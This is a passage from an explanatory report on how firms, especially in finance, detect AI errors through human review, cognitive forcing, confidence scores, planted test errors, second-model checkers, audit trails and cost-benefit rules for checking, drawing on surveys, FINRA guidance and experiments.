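Like the recruiters in those interviews, finance firms mostly rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes, and many of their staff think some still get through. In September 2026, Macabacus, whose software helps bankers prepare financial models and presentations, published a survey of its users. Randall reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Only 23% of firms had what Macabacus calls comprehensive guardrails, meaning approved tools, accuracy checks, brand rules and a structured review. Of the people who used AI daily or weekly, 36% worked at firms with no guardrails.

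Of the people counted in the 62% figure, 46% described their situation as "probably, but no one noticed", so they suspected that an error had got out but had no particular one in mind. Macabacus also sells AI-powered review tools, so it benefits if firms worry about errors. Its press release, *62% of financial services professionals* (2026), refers to a survey of the company's 75,000 users, but that is the number of customers, and neither the release nor Randall's article gives the number of respondents.

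In a survey of more than 2,000 people by Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, 26% of the executives said that internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached investors, other outsiders or the board, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*. This figure shows only how many executives knew of at least one such error, and it misses errors at firms that never audit their AI output. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports that 84% of the executives were somewhat or very confident in AI output in an annual report without human review.

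In the Macabacus survey, 43% of analysts and associates said AI had made them more confident in their work, compared with 29% of vice presidents and directors. Randall sees a danger in this gap because the juniors produce the documents that the seniors have to check. But the gap would be more worrying if it were reversed, because a firm should want its reviewers to be the more doubtful group.

### What FINRA expects

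FINRA, the American brokerage regulator, has no rule specific to generative AI. *GenAI*, the AI section of its 2026 oversight report, explains that existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. The most important one here is Rule 3110, which requires a firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business.

The report then lists practices that firms "may want to consider", including formal approval before staff start using a tool, tests of its accuracy and reliability, stored prompts and outputs, a record of which model version the firm used and when, and human review with regular checks for errors and bias. These are suggestions, so a firm could ignore all of them without breaking a rule, provided that its supervision was reasonable in some other way. A later FINRA post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, states that it creates no new legal requirements.

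The 2027 edition of FINRA's oversight report came out on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The new edition focuses on AI agents, which can compound an early mistake. FINRA suggests keeping them out of trading, payment and account systems, logging what they do, and deciding in advance who can shut them down.

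FINRA doesn't appear to have brought a case over generative AI output so far, but two recent cases about ordinary emails show what one might look like. LeapRate's *First Citizens Investor Services Fined by FINRA* (2026) reports a $500,000 fine, partly under Rule 3110, for leaving more than 3.5 million staff emails unreviewed. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions June 2026* describes a broker who sent over a thousand emails with misleading or exaggerated statements, all of which supervisors marked "compliant" without looking further. An adviser's manager who approved AI-drafted letters the same way would be in a similar position.

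### Doubting, checking and relying

A reviewer has to get through several steps to stop an error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three of them: scepticism (thinking that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). People may also look something up and still miss the mistake. The article reviews earlier studies and contains no new experiment. Analysis Group (2026), the economic consultancy where O'Laughlin works, announced its publication in *Current Opinion in Psychology*.

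Suppose an AI adviser makes 100 false statements. Users doubt 50 of them, look up 30 and find that 20 are false, so they rely on the other 80. A warning that makes them doubt 90 statements won't help if they still look up only 30, but a link that makes checking easier might. Experimenters who measure only reliance can't tell which step needs attention. Nearly all of the 18 studies in the review measured reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism.

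Few of those studies involved a company's own AI adviser in real use. Researchers mostly used search engines, quizzes and medical questions. Blanchard and colleagues also found no study that compared different kinds of content, so nobody knows whether people check a figure or a policy more readily than other statements.

People who have good information to hand may still be misled by AI errors. In *When Hallucinations Travel*, 295 people reviewed standardised information about medicines, received an AI reply and then chose a medication. Replies with more serious hallucinations changed how they understood one of the risks.

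### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A firm can make reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people stop and think before they can continue. Answering first prevents the AI's answer from becoming the reviewer's starting point, and it shows the firm where the reviewer and the AI disagree.

Those disagreements are useful even when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer is right in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree in 26 cases. The AI is right in 18 of these and the reviewer in 8, so the reviewer shouldn't automatically overrule the AI. If a colleague investigates all 26 and finds the right answer each time, the firm corrects 8 of the AI's 10 errors without having to investigate the other 74 cases. The method works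 less well if the AI and the reviewer tend to get the same hard cases wrong.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises the early evidence as showing that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least for single decisions. The best-known experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues, was about nutrition choices and predates the current LLMs. But in a later study, 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forms of forcing failed, particularly with participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) also cites research in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

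Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on 214 people doing AI-assisted writing tasks closer to office work, such as a report based on a long set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging whether the draft was ready, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, and another answered questions about what would happen if one of its steps changed. A third group answered both sets and a fourth answered neither.

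The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing the mental effort that people reported. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a firm that chose its review questions by staff preference would have picked the less effective set. Combining the two sets seemed no better than using one, and possibly worse.

A question of the first kind about the Polish ready-meals memo might be "Which parts of Poland does the growth rate cover?" The analyst can't answer that by rereading the memo's conclusion.

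### Explanations

An AI's explanation lets a reviewer look for flaws in its reasoning, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer feel complete. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that explanations make people more likely to accept advice, whether the advice is right or wrong, and less willing to ask follow-up questions.

Whether explanations help seems to depend on how much effort it takes to check the answer. In five older maze-solving experiments with 731 people, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem alone. A route drawn on a maze is quick to check because it's easy to see whether it crosses a wall. Checking a paragraph on why brand A will outgrow brand B takes longer, because the reader has to go back to the spreadsheet and the interviews.

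In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people who saw explanations overrode both correct and incorrect advice less often. The false override rates in the table are calculated from the other two rows and the advice's 75% accuracy.

| | Recommendation only | Separate verdicts with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden | 44% | 35% |
| Right advice overridden | About 32% | About 22% |
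| Right decisions | 62% | 67% |

A firm that worries mainly about missed errors might still prefer to show only the recommendation. The separate verdicts may also partly explain the second group's better score.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. The researchers suggest that software could find and highlight these. That would help with the résumé screeners whose reasons contradicted their decisions, but not with a consistent client letter that leaves out the cash for a tax bill.

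### Confidence scores

A confidence score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time. A simple way to get a score is to ask the model for one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that it works better to sample the model's answer repeatedly, take the most common answer, and use its share of the runs as the score. If eight out of ten runs recommend the same candidate, the score is 80%.

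With calibrated scores, a firm can direct its reviewers to the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 answers have a score of 95% and the other 20 have a score of 60%. The first group should contain about 4 errors and the second about 8. Reviewers who check only the second group would cover about two thirds of the errors with a fifth of the work.

Repeating a question doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. GPT-4 tended to choose the wrong brand for the BCG consultants, so its wrong answer might have received a high consistency score. A firm still has to compare the scores with known answers.

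A model's output can also express doubt in words. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which first-person phrases like "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's reliance on an LLM's answers. This improves decisions only if the phrases appear mostly with wrong answers. If they appear just as often with right ones, people will also reject more good advice.

Telling people how accurate a system is overall can also help. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked people to spot lies in transcripts from a game show. People with a poor AI adviser whose accuracy they didn't know did worse than they would have alone, but recovered once they learned how accurate it was. A good adviser helped whether or not they knew its accuracy. But people don't always act on such information. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study knew that their best tool was almost never wrong,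 yet they overrode it in 15% of cases.

### Warnings

A general warning is the cheapest safeguard and has the weakest evidence that it works. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis, some of whom saw the standard notice that it can make mistakes. The notice made no clear difference to how they used its advice. In another study, warnings made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the effect of the false claims they read.

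More intrusive warnings can reduce reliance on AI without helping people judge when to rely on it. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people advice from an LLM on logic questions from a law school entrance test and on numerical estimates. They tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that left people to work out the final answer. All three reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, probably because people also rejected more correct answers.

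A small rise in needless changes can cancel the benefit of catching more errors. Suppose a warning raises the share of AI errors a reviewer catches from 40% to 50%, but also raises the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes from 2% to 4%. If the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 10 more cases and spoils 18 more.

Targeted warnings look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues found that telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them spot its errors and make better use of its advice in three different tasks. An investment firm could base such warnings on the findings on client profiles. For example, it could tell advisers to check that the portfolio leaves enough cash for bills due within three years, which is easier to act on than a general warning that AI can make mistakes. The evidence is still limited, and the experiment predates most of the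 LLMs that firms now use.

A warning may not protect the firm from liability either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Checking the sources

Links to sources make checking easier, and they seem to work better than explanations. *Is That Clear?* cites an experiment in which people rejected more of an LLM's wrong answers when it gave sources. A link helps only if someone opens it and the source is sound, as the consultancies' reports showed.

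Many people don't check even when they can. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that chatbot users still relied on wrong answers when they had access to fact-checking. Those who consulted other AI sources were more accurate, but those who searched the web were not. Users chose how to check, so the more careful ones may have preferred the AI sources. A warm, friendly style also made users agree more with the chatbot when it was wrong.

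Web searches can do harm if the results repeat the same false claim, as could happen when the airline manager looks up loyalty points. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) also discusses this risk.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if each assumes that somebody else has checked the output. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an American lawsuit in which a lawyer filed a document citing cases that did not exist. The trial court relied on those cases in its order, and only the appeal court corrected the error. A firm can avoid this by recording who opened each source and which passage supports the claim, because an approval signature alone doesn't show that anyone checked.

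### Planting errors to test reviewers

A firm can measure its reviewers' detection rate by secretly planting known errors in documents and counting how many the reviewers catch. Surprising but true statements in the same documents help measure the false override rate, which is how often reviewers wrongly reject correct statements.

Firms can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a firm plants 20 errors in a month's reports, and its reviewers catch 12 of them, or 60%, along with 30 real errors. If real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, the reports contained about 30/0.6 = 50 real errors, and about 20 got through. With only 20 planted errors, though, the detection rate is uncertain. It could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%, which would mean that between 8 and 45 real errors got through.

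The assumption about difficulty matters more than the sample size. A reviewer who catches every misspelt company name may miss a growth rate for the wrong region. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether LLMs can detect flaws planted in the designs of machine-learning experiments, uses human reviewers to check the planted flaws. The reviewers see the original and altered designs side by side and choose the sounder one, then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it is real and important. A firm could have a second expert vet its planted errors in the same way, and it must remove the errors before anything goes to a client.

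Few results from real workplaces show whether checks on AI output work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes testing how well people at AI developers review AI agents' work, and reports that nobody has published such a test.

### A second model as checker

Firms can also plant errors to test an AI checker. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into 10 published psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because different systems tended to miss different errors.

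The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, information that Litvak had deleted from a paper. Unlike a false figure, an omission gives the checker nothing on the page to question. Some of the most serious business errors in this field are also omissions, such as an investment recommendation that ignores a tax bill or a brand comparison that leaves out the transfer of a product line. A checker is more likely to catch them if the firm supplies the client's file or the interview notes, along with a list of facts that the document must address, so that it can look for each one.

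Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so his test can't show whether using all the systems together would be practical. If each of five systems wrongly flagged 5% of the sound statements in a report, independently of the others, one system would flag 10 of 200 sound statements and all five together would flag about 45. Someone would have to review each flag, and after a few dozen false alarms might start to dismiss correct flags too.

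Psychology papers also differ from client reports, and a deliberately planted error may be easier to find than one an LLM produces. A second model may share the first one's errors, as GPT-4o's stock-market forecasts suggested. A checker that can read the source documents, like the one in the McKinsey project, relies less on the second model's own opinions than one that reads only the finished text.

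### Audit trails

An audit trail is a record of what the AI did, including the prompt, the model version, the sources and any later changes. When Macabacus asked people what would make them more confident in AI output, 27% chose a full record of what the AI had changed. Another 27% chose mandatory human review, and 25% chose automatic checks in the software they already used.

People who read such records can still miss the errors in them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With the usual step-by-step log, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

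This seems to conflict with the experiment on writing plans, in which attention to assumptions reduced overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues made people answer questions about the assumptions, while the new display only showed the assumptions. That may explain the different results, but the tasks also differed, so this is a guess. Still, it suggests that a firm shouldn't expect much from just giving reviewers more to read.

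Records are more useful after someone has found an error. If an analyst discovers that a growth rate covers only large cities, the log can list the other memos that used the same figure and the clients who received them. Deloitte's readers had no such list. A firm can also use a log to compare the AI's original recommendation with the final decision, to learn what its reviewers changed and whether the changes were improvements.

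### What checking costs

According to Randall, 85% of respondents to the Macabacus survey spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated models and other content before it went to a client. A check that long can easily cancel the time AI saves. The BCG consultants who used GPT-4 finished the brand case seven minutes sooner than those without it, so a half-hour check would have made them 23 minutes slower. But it might also have prevented some of their wrong recommendations, which would have been worth far more than the lost time.

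Checking an output is worthwhile if the errors it prevents cost more than the reviewer's time and any needless changes. Let *p* be the chance that the output contains a serious error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, *c* the cost of the reviewer's time and *M* the loss from wrongly changing a correct output. With detection rate *d* and false override rate *f*, the condition is

*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fM*

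Suppose a reviewer costs €80 an hour and each check takes 30 minutes, so each check costs €40 (*c*). Suppose also that the chance of a serious error is 5%, that the reviewer catches 60% of serious errors, and that needless changes do no harm. The losses in the table are invented.

| Output | Loss from a missed error | Expected saving from a check | Cost of a check | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
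| Pension recommendation | €20,000 | €600 | €40 | Check every one |
| Market summary for an internal meeting | €1,000 | €30 | €40 | Check a sample |
| List of possible product names | €50 | €1.50 | €40 | Don't check |

The firm checks the sample in the second row to estimate the error rate. At a 5% error rate, checking every summary costs more than it saves. Above about 6.7%, full checking would save more than it costs, but the firm would know the rate had risen that far only if it had kept checking a sample.

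Reviewers need to check large samples to find rare errors. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A reviewer would rarely see either, but 10,000 cases would contain about 147 hallucinations and 345 omissions. A reviewer who never misses an error would need to check 86 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one omission, and 203 to have the same chance of finding a hallucination. A reviewer who notices only 60% of omissions would need to check 144 cases to have a 95% chance of finding one.

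Checking a sample of AI outputs leaves errors in the unchecked cases uncorrected. Sampling is therefore not enough for personal investment recommendations, because the adviser needs a reasonable basis for each one. In hiring, firms should sample rejected applicants as well as the shortlist, or they will miss good candidates whom the AI ranked too low.

Firms can check AI output without fully reviewing every answer. Software can check at almost no cost that every portfolio adds up to 100% and every cited title exists. People can then review a random sample, the answers with low confidence scores and the cases where two models disagree. The random sample is essential because only it can reveal errors the other signals miss. Faults that show up only across many outputs need separate tests, such as back-tests, bias audits and repeated requests with one client fact changed.

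*Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when checking is more worthwhile to them. A firm that measures analysts by the number of memos they finish gives them a reason to skip the check, even if its AI policy requires one.

Any such policy also depends on the model version. A firm that has found three errors in 300 summaries has a rough error rate for the version that wrote them, but knows much less about how often its replacement will make mistakes. This is a practical reason to record model versions, as FINRA suggests. When the supplier changes the model, the firm can go back to checking every output until it has a new error rate.
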